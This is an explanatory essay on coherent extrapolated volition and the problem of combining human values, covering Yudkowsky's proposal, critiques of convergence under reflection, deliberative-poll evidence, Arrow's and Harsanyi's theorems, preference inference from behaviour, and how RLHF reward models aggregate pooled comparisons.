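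Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives a more realistic case of muddle. Someone choosing a pizza topping prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could point out the circle and ask again. But if the new answer varied wildly with how the helper explained the problem, the muddle would have become spread. The helper might then do better to let the person choose a topping and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

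### Acting only where wishes agree

In Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the word "coherent" is an instruction to the AI to act only where people's wishes fit together and to keep options open elsewhere. LessWrong's entry on the proposal quotes his denial that he was predicting everyone's wishes would fit together. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want to stop a machine from turning them into paper clips, yet people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore stop the machine and leave pizza toppings alone.

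Coherence increases as more people agree and as their wishes become stronger or more settled, and it decreases as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. Yudkowsky wanted blocking an action to be easier than winning support for one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant descendants would hugely value cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

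The 2001 superposition looked for the region where panhuman preferences were most concentrated. The 2004 version starts from whole individuals, including everything they have learned, and compares their extrapolated wishes. This gives it actual wishes to compare, which shared emotions alone could not supply. In a deadlock, such as the town divided over its church bell, the earlier method would pick ten rings a day or none, while the later one would leave the decision to the town.

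The change also weakens determined minorities. Under the superposition, the 300 people who wanted everything for their own group could win because the objections of the other 700 did not lower the group's score. After the change, those objections could block them. But the 300 could also object to equal shares, which might leave no coherent wish about how to divide the goods. If the AI then did nothing, whoever already had the most would keep it, so even acting only on agreement can favour one side.

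Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky worried that they would make it too hard to improve the AI's first procedure, since any large change would need nearly everyone's support. He decided that a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the procedure entirely.

Arbital reduces the conditions of extrapolation to more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge with somewhat more self-control. It drops the condition of growing up together. It also recommends against attempting CEV with the first advanced AI because the task is too difficult. It says that humans probably do not all embody the same implicit moral questions, which is more cautious than Yudkowsky's 2008 view that denying another human being a shared morality would be extreme.

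### Reasons to expect agreement

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to remove several causes of disagreement. People guess differently about facts, reason badly, have impulses they wish were weaker, and base some decisions on desires they would not want counted. Correcting these faults could bring people closer to agreement.

Correcting a factual mistake can also create disagreement. Ines would support the death penalty if each execution prevented at least one murder, but Tom would require at least ten. If both wrongly believed that executions prevented none, they would both oppose it. If they then learned that the true number was five, Ines would support it and Tom would still oppose it.

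He also used his laser comparison again to argue that hatreds cancel out while love adds up. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, as may Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, but these hatreds have different targets. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. The argument works for love as impartial as theirs, but not for parents' love of their own children.

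Agreement seems most likely on avoiding disasters, because people need to be alive and fed to carry out almost any plan. Yudkowsky guessed that the more obvious a necessity is, the more likely people's volitions are to converge on it. Predicting a whole population may also be easier than predicting its members. An AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would accept a proposal, without being able to predict any one person's decision. He thought this could be enough for what he called emergency first aid, rather than for planning humanity's future on its behalf.

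People may accept the same procedure for working out what they would want on reflection, even if they expect different answers. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree that experiments should settle it. But both physicists are measuring the same thing. If two people's extrapolated wishes differed, each could be right about their own, and accepting the procedure would not have brought them any closer to agreement.

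Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent. The programmers could then try another reasonable definition of "want", but each attempt would make them more likely to find apparent agreement by luck. In discussing what the programmers should do if they could not accept the result, Yudkowsky allowed them about three tries and warned strongly against sixteen. If each definition had a 10% chance of seeming coherent by luck, at least one of three would seem coherent 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), and at least one of sixteen would 81% of the time.

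### When more reflection brings less agreement

In the blog post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, Stuart Armstrong argued that the further people's values are extrapolated, the harder it is to make them cohere. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, since ideology is a poor predictor of whether someone is polite or kind. It better predicts how they vote and which charities they support, and best predicts how they would redesign the universe if they could. He thought one person's ideal universe would nearly always be hell for the others, and extrapolation moves people away from everyday life and towards those ideals.

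Armstrong suggested finding humanity's coherent wishes first and extrapolating them afterwards. This would preserve the agreement that everyday life produces but lose any agreement that depends on correcting mistakes. If executions prevented no murders, Ines and Tom would agree about the death penalty once they knew it. Under Armstrong's order, their present opposing wishes would cancel out first, leaving no shared wish to extrapolate.

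One reply to the post was that the AI should extrapolate people's values by giving them accurate expectations of life in each possible world, rather than simply developing their slogans. A libertarian who could foresee an ordinary day in a libertarian utopia in detail might find some of it unpleasant. People would probably drop some ideals that appeal only in outline. But a monk and an explorer could each foresee the other's life perfectly and still prefer their own.

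Someone else expected people to compromise on a joint plan instead of trying to conquer those they disagreed with. That might well happen, but people can agree to a compromise without sharing an ideal. If one family wants to live by the sea and another in the mountains, they may agree to live by a lake without either coming to prefer it.

*Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) gives a different reason to expect failure. Any prediction about humanity is a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and there may be no single volition that holds across all of them. Hibbard adds that the laws of physics are not yet settled, which makes it even harder to predict what people would eventually want.

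Yudkowsky's idea of spread already allowed for a range of futures, and uncertainty about physics gives little reason to doubt that people will keep wanting to eat. Hibbard's other objection is harder to answer. He granted that history might settle into a final state, but he thought the past suggests it won't, and that a theory should not depend on it settling. Yudkowsky imagined checking someone's opinions after fifty years of further growth. If those opinions would change again by five hundred years, the description depends on when the AI stops, and whoever chooses the stopping point has some influence over what humanity is said to value.

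### The order in which people learn

Reflection is path-dependent if the values a person ends up with depend on the order in which they encounter facts, experiences and arguments. Beliefs about facts need not depend on order in this way. If one piece of evidence doubles the odds that a man is guilty and another cuts them to a third, the final odds are two-thirds of what they were, whichever comes first. No similar rule guarantees that two moral arguments will have the same combined effect in either order.

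Suppose Ruth hears an argument that suffering matters equally in every species, and another that people owe special loyalty to their own kind. Whichever she hears first convinces her and gives her a reason to reject the other. She could therefore end up with either view, depending on the order, and she would be satisfied with her reasoning in both cases. With five independent pairs of arguments like this, she could end up with any of 2⁵, or 32, combinations of views.

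Acquired tastes raise the same difficulty. Commenters on the post *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026) discussed people who dislike their first beer but come to enjoy it if they persist. Those who persist are glad they did, and those who give up don't miss it, so both outcomes are stable. One commenter suspected that good and evil might be acquired tastes too. Another replied that such differences arise because people stop reflecting too early, and that desires that brought them nothing of value would fade if they kept reinterpreting earlier lessons in light of later ones. He said this had happened to him with prescribed opioids, which he thought about for a month after his first dose but no longer enjoyed when he tried them again.

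That reply works best when people share a deeper aim they can use to judge the results of acting on a desire. The opioids disappointed someone who wanted a good life as well as the pleasure of a dose. If Ruth's two arguments rest on equally deep aims, there is no deeper aim for further reflection to draw on.

A person could give their present self a veto over later changes in their values. Commenters worried that a long series of small changes, each reasonable, could eventually turn a kind person into a psychopath who approved of the result. A veto would protect against this, but it would also preserve the person's present mistakes. An ancient Roman who used it to stay recognizably Roman might never have come to oppose slavery.

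Yudkowsky's proposal partly addresses path dependence. He mentions working out the extrapolation in more than one way and measuring how much the results differ. An AI could therefore extrapolate Ruth's wishes with the arguments in each order and act only on the wishes that appeared both times. The result would not depend on which argument came first, but the common description would leave out her views about animals.

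He accepted that the choice of starting procedure raises the problem again for humanity as a whole. Different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each best by its own standards. He didn't mind which one humanity reached, as long as it was a good place to live. That may be a sensible attitude for someone choosing a future, but it means giving up the idea that there is one right account of what humanity values.

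### Small differences between human hearts

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why warnings about AI values would not also apply to people. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future could lose nearly all its worth if the system controlling it lacked just one part of human values. A system without an aversion to boredom, for instance, might replay a single perfect experience forever.

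Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would accept such a future, or be content to live in a machine that gave them pleasant illusions. If they still felt that way after reflection, by Yudkowsky's standard it would be nearly as dangerous to put them in charge of the universe as an AI that only made paper clips.

Two sets of values can recommend the same actions in familiar situations but very different ones when someone pursues them to an extreme. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through San Francisco and then end on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict rules all approve of giving to charity, but their ideal universes have little in common.

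How much a difference in values matters depends on how the values work. In an invented example, Lena and Omar each divide 100 units of resources between comfort and adventure. Lena weights comfort at 0.6 and adventure at 0.4, and Omar does the reverse.

| How resources produce value | Lena's ideal division | Its value to Omar, compared with his own ideal |
|---|---|---|
| In direct proportion | 100 to comfort, 0 to adventure | 67% |
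| By their square root, so that extra units matter less and less | 69 to comfort, 31 to adventure | 92% |

Lena's rule would not be a catastrophe for Omar in either case. But suppose Omar thinks comfort is worthless without any adventure, and Lena gives adventure no weight. Her ideal world would then be worth nothing to him, even if they agreed about everything else. Differences in how much weight people give the same concerns may therefore be fairly harmless, but it can be disastrous for someone if another person entirely lacks a concern they consider indispensable.

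The example treats Lena's and Omar's values as fixed, but reflection might first lead those values to converge. Carlsmith calls strong convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He doubts that moral reflection is constrained in the way factual inquiry is. A false belief leads to failed predictions, but if there are no objective moral facts, a person reflecting on their values has only their starting point and the demand for consistency to guide them. People's starting points are closer to one another than to an AI's, and Carlsmith asks how close they must be to converge. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves, their families or their communities, which would keep their goals different even if they reasoned perfectly.

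If the argument is taken to its limit, people should trust nobody else with the future, and not even their own later selves, since a book or a love affair might change their values. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paper clips, and he doubts several of the argument's assumptions, including that a single agent will push the future to an extreme. Still, shared genes and similar brains are not enough to show that human differences would stay small, which would take evidence about how reflection affects people.

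### What a dictator would want

The April 2026 blog post *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that if Putin had everything he wanted, no longer had to fight for power, and could make himself wiser, he would probably create a world full of happy people. Much of what dictators do serves to keep them in power, so a ruler who could not lose it would have no need to rig elections or crush rivals. Putin also has friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty. If he wanted revenge on particular enemies, their suffering would be terrible but small compared with the flourishing of a civilization spread across the stars.

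The post claims that others would find Putin's ideal world good, at least compared with an empty universe or one run by an AI with inhuman goals. It does not claim that he would converge on anyone else's values, and it allows that humans might diverge radically as they reflect. Two people can find each other's ideals acceptable without sharing them. For example, Omar could live quite well in a world designed by Lena if she gave adventure some weight.

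Critics replied that some people enjoy terrorizing others for its own sake. A ruler of this kind would want victims who really suffered, so security would not remove his reason for cruelty. A religious zealot who saw hell as part of a just world might still want it after losing his belief in God. A selfish ruler might also save most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keep only a small court around him, leaving no vast happy civilization to outweigh the suffering. One critic thought human extinction would be better than giving Putin control of an AI as capable as humans.

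Replying to such objections, the post's author was more than 90% confident about Putin in particular. A commenter on the later post guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure, and that the share might be about 10% among those who gain power. Neither offered data to test these figures. The same commenter had looked at hereditary rulers who lived without much pressure and judged about half of them fairly good, blaming many of the others' failings on the nobles around them. Someone else noted that people commonly blame a king's advisers, and have obvious reasons to do so whether or not the advisers are at fault.

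Yudkowsky had worried about the same possibility on a larger scale. If 80% of people remained selfish after extrapolation, they might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since the rule would do the selfish majority no harm. He thought most people do wish to be better, but admitted that he was relying on intuition and called this "worthless reasoning". Arbital suggests a safeguard in which the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors determine whether the result is accepted. If it were rejected, the AI would start again without any part of a person that would ignore everyone else's welfare if it had unchecked power. This might produce a better future, but the second result would leave out some of humanity's values.

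### What changes when people deliberate

Nobody can observe ideal reflection, but researchers have surveyed people before and after a few days of organized discussion. In a deliberative poll, randomly sampled citizens answer questions about public issues, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts, and then answer the same questions again.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used data from such polls to test whether discussion gives people's preferences a common structure. Suppose a town must choose a low, medium or high tax. If everyone sees the choice as one of how much to spend, a person whose favourite is the high tax should prefer medium to low. Preferences that fit a common line in this way are called single-peaked. After deliberation, more people's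 preferences fitted such a line. The increase was larger for issues that had received less public attention, and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Discussion seems to have helped people see the question in the same way, but they did not generally agree more about which option was best.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a later trial in which more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five major issues. Compared with a control group, Democrats and Republicans did move substantially towards each other on policy, and they became less hostile to the other party.

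Discussion among like-minded people can also push groups apart. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative, so the gap between the two cities widened while each group became more united. The result of Yudkowsky's condition that people grow up farther together may therefore depend on whom the AI imagines them growing up with.

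All of this is weak evidence about ideal reflection in either direction. A weekend is too short for most people to reconsider their religion or their idea of a good life, so disagreement at the end of it does not show that they would still disagree after fifty years. Agreement may come from politeness, or from briefing material that omits the most divisive arguments. These studies also mostly measured opinions about policy, which can change when people learn more about taxes or immigration, even if their values stay the same.

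### Convergence on liberal values

Yudkowsky thought that moral ideas had improved greatly over a few thousand years, and gave the end of slavery and of segregated buses in America as examples. The philosopher Michael Huemer has argued that the best explanation for societies' movement towards liberal values is that people are gradually discovering moral truths. If he is right, further reflection should continue the trend.

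Cofnas argues instead that self-interest and prosperity have made societies more liberal. If so, there is much less reason to expect values to converge on reflection. Extrapolation adds knowledge and thought, and knowledge alone might not make people tolerant if the past change came from wealth. The liberal trend is also less uniform than the examples suggest. Jackson and Medvedev found that values emphasizing tolerance and self-expression have diverged between countries since 1981, though countries can grow apart while all moving in the same direction.

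Some of the historical change is probably the kind that extrapolation would produce. People who defended slavery because they believed slaves were incapable of governing themselves were wrong about a fact, and learning the truth could have changed their minds. Others knew that slaves could govern themselves and kept them because it was profitable. Their defeat by war or law is weak evidence of what they would have wanted on reflection.

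Arbital distinguishes moral change from moral progress. If a civilization altered its members' brains so that they were permanently blissful and cared about nothing else, their values would have converged, but few people today would call that an improvement. Arbital therefore counts changes as progress when they come from new facts, more arguments or better self-knowledge, not just because they happened later.

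It is hard to check a predicted future by asking people whether they like it. Yudkowsky notes that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. He considered letting one broad-minded person look at the AI's prediction and answer only yes or no. That person might be horrified because the extrapolation had failed, or because their own values were mistaken.

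## Combining many people's values into one description

If people still ranked their values differently after reflection had corrected everyone's factual mistakes, a single ranking for humanity would need a rule for combining the individual rankings. An obvious rule is to let the majority decide between each pair of values, but this sometimes produces no ranking.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

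In an invented example, a society consists of three equally large groups with these priorities:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | liberty | equality | security |
| Teachers | equality | security | liberty |
| Sailors | security | liberty | equality |

Farmers and sailors prefer liberty to equality, so liberty wins by two to one. Farmers and teachers prefer equality to security, so equality wins by the same margin. But teachers and sailors prefer security to liberty, so the majority's preferences form a circle even though each person's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet published this "paradox of voting" in 1785.

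Whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the result. If the society first votes between liberty and equality, liberty wins and then loses to security. If it starts with equality and security, equality wins and then loses to liberty. Starting with security and liberty makes equality the final winner.

Surveys that report only average ratings can't reveal such a circle. If everyone in the example rates their first value 6, their second 4 and their third 2, each value averages 4. If a few farmers rated liberty slightly higher, it would have the highest average, even though two-thirds of the society prefer security to it. Schwartz and Bardi found that benevolence comes first and power last in most countries, so a circle involving those two is unlikely, but values with close averages could still form one.

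### Arrow's five conditions

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions he imposed, in what is now their standard form:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works for any consistent rankings that people might have.
- *Social ordering.* The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
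- *Weak Pareto.* If everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking puts it higher.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is nobody whose preferences the combined ranking always follows.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The combined ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting meets all of them except social ordering. Anyone who wants a combined ranking must therefore give up a condition or use more information than people's rankings contain.

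The Borda count gives up independence. With three options, each person gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. Suppose 60 people rank liberty first, equality second and security third, while 40 rank equality first, security second and liberty third. Liberty would beat either of the other values by 60 to 40 in a direct vote, but equality wins the Borda count with 140 points, against 120 for liberty and 40 for security. Liberty would have won if security had not been on the list, so a researcher using this rule could reverse the order of liberty and equality by adding a third value to the questionnaire.

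The extra information may be relevant, since the 40 people rank liberty last and may care especially little about it. But rankings are a crude measure of how much people care, and people can misreport them. If the 60 claimed to rank equality last, liberty would win with 120 points, and equality would fall to 80.

Unrestricted domain is easier to give up if people's rankings have a common structure. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that majority voting always yields a ranking if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, like the preferences about taxes that deliberative polls encourage. The top option is then the favourite of the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are lined up by their favourites. The farmers, teachers and sailors don't fit this pattern. When preferences over three options are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last,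 but each of their three values is some group's last choice. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, leaves the proof as an exercise.

One could also object that humanity has only one actual set of rankings, so a description of them need not work for every set people might have had. The economist Ian Little raised a similar objection in 1952. If tastes changed, he wrote, there would be a new world and a new order, and the new order need not correspond to the old one in any particular way. This objection is more convincing for a description than for a voting system, which has to work for voters whose preferences nobody knows yet. But even if the objection succeeds, someone describing the actual society of farmers, teachers and sailors still has no reason to put one of their values first.

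Suppose ties in the combined ranking no longer have to be consistent, so that liberty can tie with equality and equality with security while security ranks above liberty. Allan Gibbard proved that any rule that relaxes only this requirement gives each member of some group a veto. The combined ranking follows the group when its members all agree, and never reverses any member's ranking of two values. If the group is the whole population, one value ranks above another only when everyone ranks it higher. Liberty, equality and security would then all tie.

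Few people would accept a dictatorship or a description that contradicts a unanimous preference. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising alternative is to use richer information, including comparisons of different people's well-being.

### When the vote and the average disagree

Suppose, in another invented example, that policy A gives 60% of people 1 unit more than policy B does, but gives the other 40% of people 4 units less. A wins the vote by 60 to 40. The average effect of choosing A is

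0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−4) = −1.0,

so B is better on average by 1.0. Unlike the vote, the average takes into account how much each side has at stake.

This result depends on the units. If the 40% had measured their loss on a scale where 1 means what the others call 4, the average would have been 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and A would have won. Preferring the first calculation requires knowing that each loser's loss is four times as large as each winner's gain. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he allowed his rules to use only rankings.

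### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The economist John Harsanyi found an argument for adding that starts from choices under risk. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, stated the theorem, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with little mathematics. In their version it has three premises:

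- What is good for each person follows expected utility theory, so the value of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.
- What is good overall follows the same theory.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall value of an outcome *x* is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

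*V*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*),

where every weight *a*ᵢ is positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why with two people dividing fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Consider two ways of using a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | both get coconuts |
| Separately | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

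In both gambles, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The gambles are equally good for each of them, so they must be equally good overall. Each outcome has a one-half chance, so if two coconuts count as zero, the value of satisfying both people equals the value of satisfying Ann alone plus the value of satisfying Bob alone.

Someone who cares about equality may reject the third premise. Tossing the coin for both people together always leaves them equally well off, but tossing it separately always leaves one disappointed. If equality matters in itself, the two gambles are not equally good overall, even though neither Ann nor Bob has a reason to prefer either one.

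The theorem shows that some weights exist but not what they are. Utility numbers have no natural unit, so doubling all of Ann's numbers and halving her weight changes nothing. Adding a principle of impartiality, under which it makes no difference who enjoys which level of well-being, puts everyone's utility on the same scale. But this principle only makes sense if one can already tell when Ann is as well off as Bob. Harsanyi thought a rational, impartial person has to act as if such comparisons were possible, even without enough facts to make them objectively.

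People also dispute what the numbers measure. If a sure but middling outcome is as good for Ann as a 70% chance of her best one, the middling outcome may be nearly as good as the best, or she may value certainty highly. Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's sum therefore need not be a sum of well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Total utility is then about 4.5 if two people have 5 units of well-being each, but about 3.2 if one has 10 and the other has none, even though total well-being is the same.

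The blog post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that has to combine everyone's preferences. It recommends putting each person's utilities on a common scale and adding them, since any other method could lead the AI to a choice that is worse for everyone. This argument supports adding utilities, but not any particular scale. The simplest scale gives each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. When A and B are the only options, this turns the sum into a majority vote, so A wins again by 0.6 to 0.4, and a person facing ruin counts as much as one facing a minor inconvenience.

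### Shared components and individual weights

One can avoid choosing these weights by describing people without combining them. The model that scored projects for the village fund does this. Its general form is

*u*ᵢ(*x*) = Σₖ *w*ᵢₖ*v*ₖ(*x*).

Here *v*ₖ(*x*) is how well outcome *x* does on component *k*, such as health or liberty, and is the same for everyone. The weight *w*ᵢₖ is how much person *i* cares about that component, and Σₖ means adding over all the components.

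Suppose three people, Nadia, Oskar and Wen, have to choose a policy on street cameras. They care only about liberty and security. Nadia weights liberty at 0.8 and security at 0.2, Oskar weights them equally, and Wen weights liberty at 0.2 and security at 0.8. (The numbers are invented.)

| Policy | Liberty | Security | Nadia | Oskar | Wen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
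| Cameras in stations | 6 | 7 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Cameras everywhere | 1 | 10 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.2 | 5.5 |

The model describes all three people exactly, but each has a different favourite, and the formula doesn't determine whose ranking should prevail. Cameras in stations have the highest average if everyone counts equally. If Nadia counted twice, having no cameras would come first, by 6.6 to about 6.4. Requiring each person's weights to add up to 1 is also a choice. It amounts to assuming that all three care equally, although Wen might not care about the outcome and Nadia might care desperately.

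The model does imply some agreement. A policy that scored 5 for liberty and 6 for security would be worse than cameras in stations for anyone who gives both components some weight. But the model guarantees this kind of unanimity only when one policy is at least as good as the other on every component.

With only two components and no negative weights, majority preferences also can't form a circle. We can line people up by how much they care about liberty relative to security. For any two policies, support then switches from one to the other at most once along the line. The person in the middle, here Oskar, is therefore always on the majority's side, so the majority's ranking is the same as his. With three components, majority preferences can form a circle again. If each farmer, teacher and sailor gives weights of 3, 2 and 1 to their first, second and third values, the model fits them all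 perfectly, but their majority preferences still form a circle.

Agent-relative values fit the formula badly because *v*ₖ(*x*) has to be the same for everyone. A component can represent "children thrive" but not "my child thrives". To include the latter, either each family needs its own component, or the component has to depend on the person as well as the outcome. The second option keeps the description short, but people with equal weights may then want different outcomes.

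### When the model is informative

With enough components, the model can describe any group. For example, each person's own scores could be one component, and each person could have a weight of 1 on their own component and 0 on all the others. The model would then fit perfectly even though no two people shared a component. Even the table about cameras proves little, because it uses six component scores and three pairs of weights to reproduce nine personal scores.

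The model is informative when a few components account for many people's scores. If 1,000 people each score 50 policies, they produce 50,000 scores. A model with two components needs only 100 component scores and 2,000 weights. If these 2,100 numbers closely reproduce the 50,000, people's values share a simple structure that could easily have been absent.

The components should also be stable across samples. Researchers could find them in one group, estimate a new person's weights from ten of that person's scores, and then try to predict the other forty. If this worked in Brazil but failed in Japan, the components would describe Brazilians but not people in general. Schwartz's circle has held up across most samples, but researchers were testing which values go together, not how accurately they predict a person's choices.

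Even a stable model leaves some doubt about what people share. Replacing the components "liberty" and "security" with "liberty plus security" and "liberty minus security" would leave Nadia's and Wen's scores unchanged. Both would give the sum a weight of 0.5, but Nadia would give the difference a weight of 0.3 and Wen −0.3. Nadia and Wen have the same two concerns in different proportions if the components are liberty and security, but they share one concern and are directly opposed on the other if the components are the sum and the difference. Both descriptions fit their scores equally well, so choosing between them has to rest on something else, such as what people have in mind when they make their choices.

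### Values without a common measure

The formula also assumes that each person has a definite weight for each component. Isaiah Berlin thought that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, uses this idea to argue against giving AI systems a fixed formula for human values. He argues that any such formula puts all outcomes in a single order, and that if some values are incommensurable, no such order exists and there are no correct weights to discover.

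One can test for this in a single person. Suppose Oskar can't decide whether to spend a year caring for his father or join an expedition. If he valued the two options equally, an extra £10 for joining the expedition would lead him to choose it. If he still can't decide, he didn't value them equally, and assigning each option a single number can't represent his attitude.

The model can accommodate this by giving Oskar a range of weights. Suppose his weight for liberty is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on security, and he prefers one policy to another only if it scores higher throughout that range. He then prefers cameras in stations to cameras everywhere, because they score 6.6 against 6.4 when liberty's weight is 0.4 and 6.4 against 4.6 when it is 0.6. He has no settled preference between cameras in stations and no cameras, because cameras in stations score higher at 0.4 (6.6 against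 5.2) but lower at 0.6 (6.4 against 6.8).

Spizzirri discusses a similar reply, in which a system keeps every option that no other option beats on all counts. He answers that this only postpones the difficulty, because the system must still pick one of these options when it acts, which takes hidden weights, an arbitrary choice or a human decision each time. This is a good objection to acting on the description as if it were complete, but a much weaker one to the description itself, since a true account of Oskar ought to leave open what he has left open. Spizzirri also assumes that Berlin is right, but someone who hesitates between two options may only be unsure what they involve.

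### What behaviour can't settle about one person

The other main objection is that even if people have exact weights, researchers must infer them from behaviour, including answers to questions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't determine even one person's values.

A person can be modelled as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, and any reward function can explain any behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. If Greta always takes a second slice of cake, she may like cake and be good at getting what she wants, hate cake and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants, or want nothing and act from fixed habits. Knowing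 what Greta would do in every possible situation would not rule out any of these explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor, doesn't help. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both Greta's wants and her planner makes the program hardly any longer, so the explanation in which she hates cake is about as simple as the one in which she likes it. An explanation in which she wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake is even simpler.

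A sensible account of a person must distinguish what the person wants from the errors they make. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account would have to include the size of such biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes sensible accounts longer than trivial ones, but they offer this part of their argument as a conjecture.

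Their own reply is that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Humans evidently have some, since they constantly judge what others want and often reach the same conclusion. For instance, it is reasonable to assume that people who cry out when they burn themselves dislike being burned. With enough such assumptions, behaviour can provide the rest of the evidence.

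This makes the problem manageable, but the assumptions can affect the result. If Wen wants cameras everywhere because she greatly overestimates crime, her weight for security may be no higher than Oskar's, but a researcher who assumes Wen is well informed will give her a higher weight. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Researchers from two countries could therefore start from different assumptions and reach different conclusions about the same people's values.

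### Pooled comparisons in machine learning

Developers of chatbots face the same problems of combination when they train a system on many people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. A program called a reward model then learns a score *u* for each response, usually on the assumption that the chance of someone preferring response *a* to response *b* is

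*e*^*u*(*a*) ÷ (*e*^*u*(*a*) + *e*^*u*(*b*)).

Each response gets one score for the whole population, even if people disagree about it. A one-point lead over another response, for example, corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people differ in ways the reward model can't observe, this method ranks responses by their Borda count, given unlimited data from randomly chosen pairs. They define a response's Borda count as the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore describes such training as a collective decision rule and points out that it can reject an option that would beat every other in a direct vote, as happened with liberty when 60 people ranked it first and 40 ranked it last.

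In Siththaranjan and colleagues' hypothetical example, a chatbot advises American students about applying to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less often. Most users gain slightly, while the poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

The choice between policies A and B has the same structure. With only two options, the Borda count is just a majority vote, so training would favour A. Comparisons would show that 40% of people prefer B, but not whether they would lose 4 units or a tenth of a unit under A. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons aren't always enough to recover the ranking by average utility. The Borda and average-utility rankings match under some conditions, such as when individual differences are like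 random noise that affects every response in the same way.

They also trained models that estimate a distribution of scores for each response, using a dataset in which people had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The models were not given the standard used for each comparison. When the researchers ranked responses by the low end of the distribution, one model ranked a harmful response above a safe one for 13% of the prompts designed to provoke harm, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. This shows that a distribution can reveal a conflict that a single score hides, but the conflict here was between two instructions, not between groups of people with different values.

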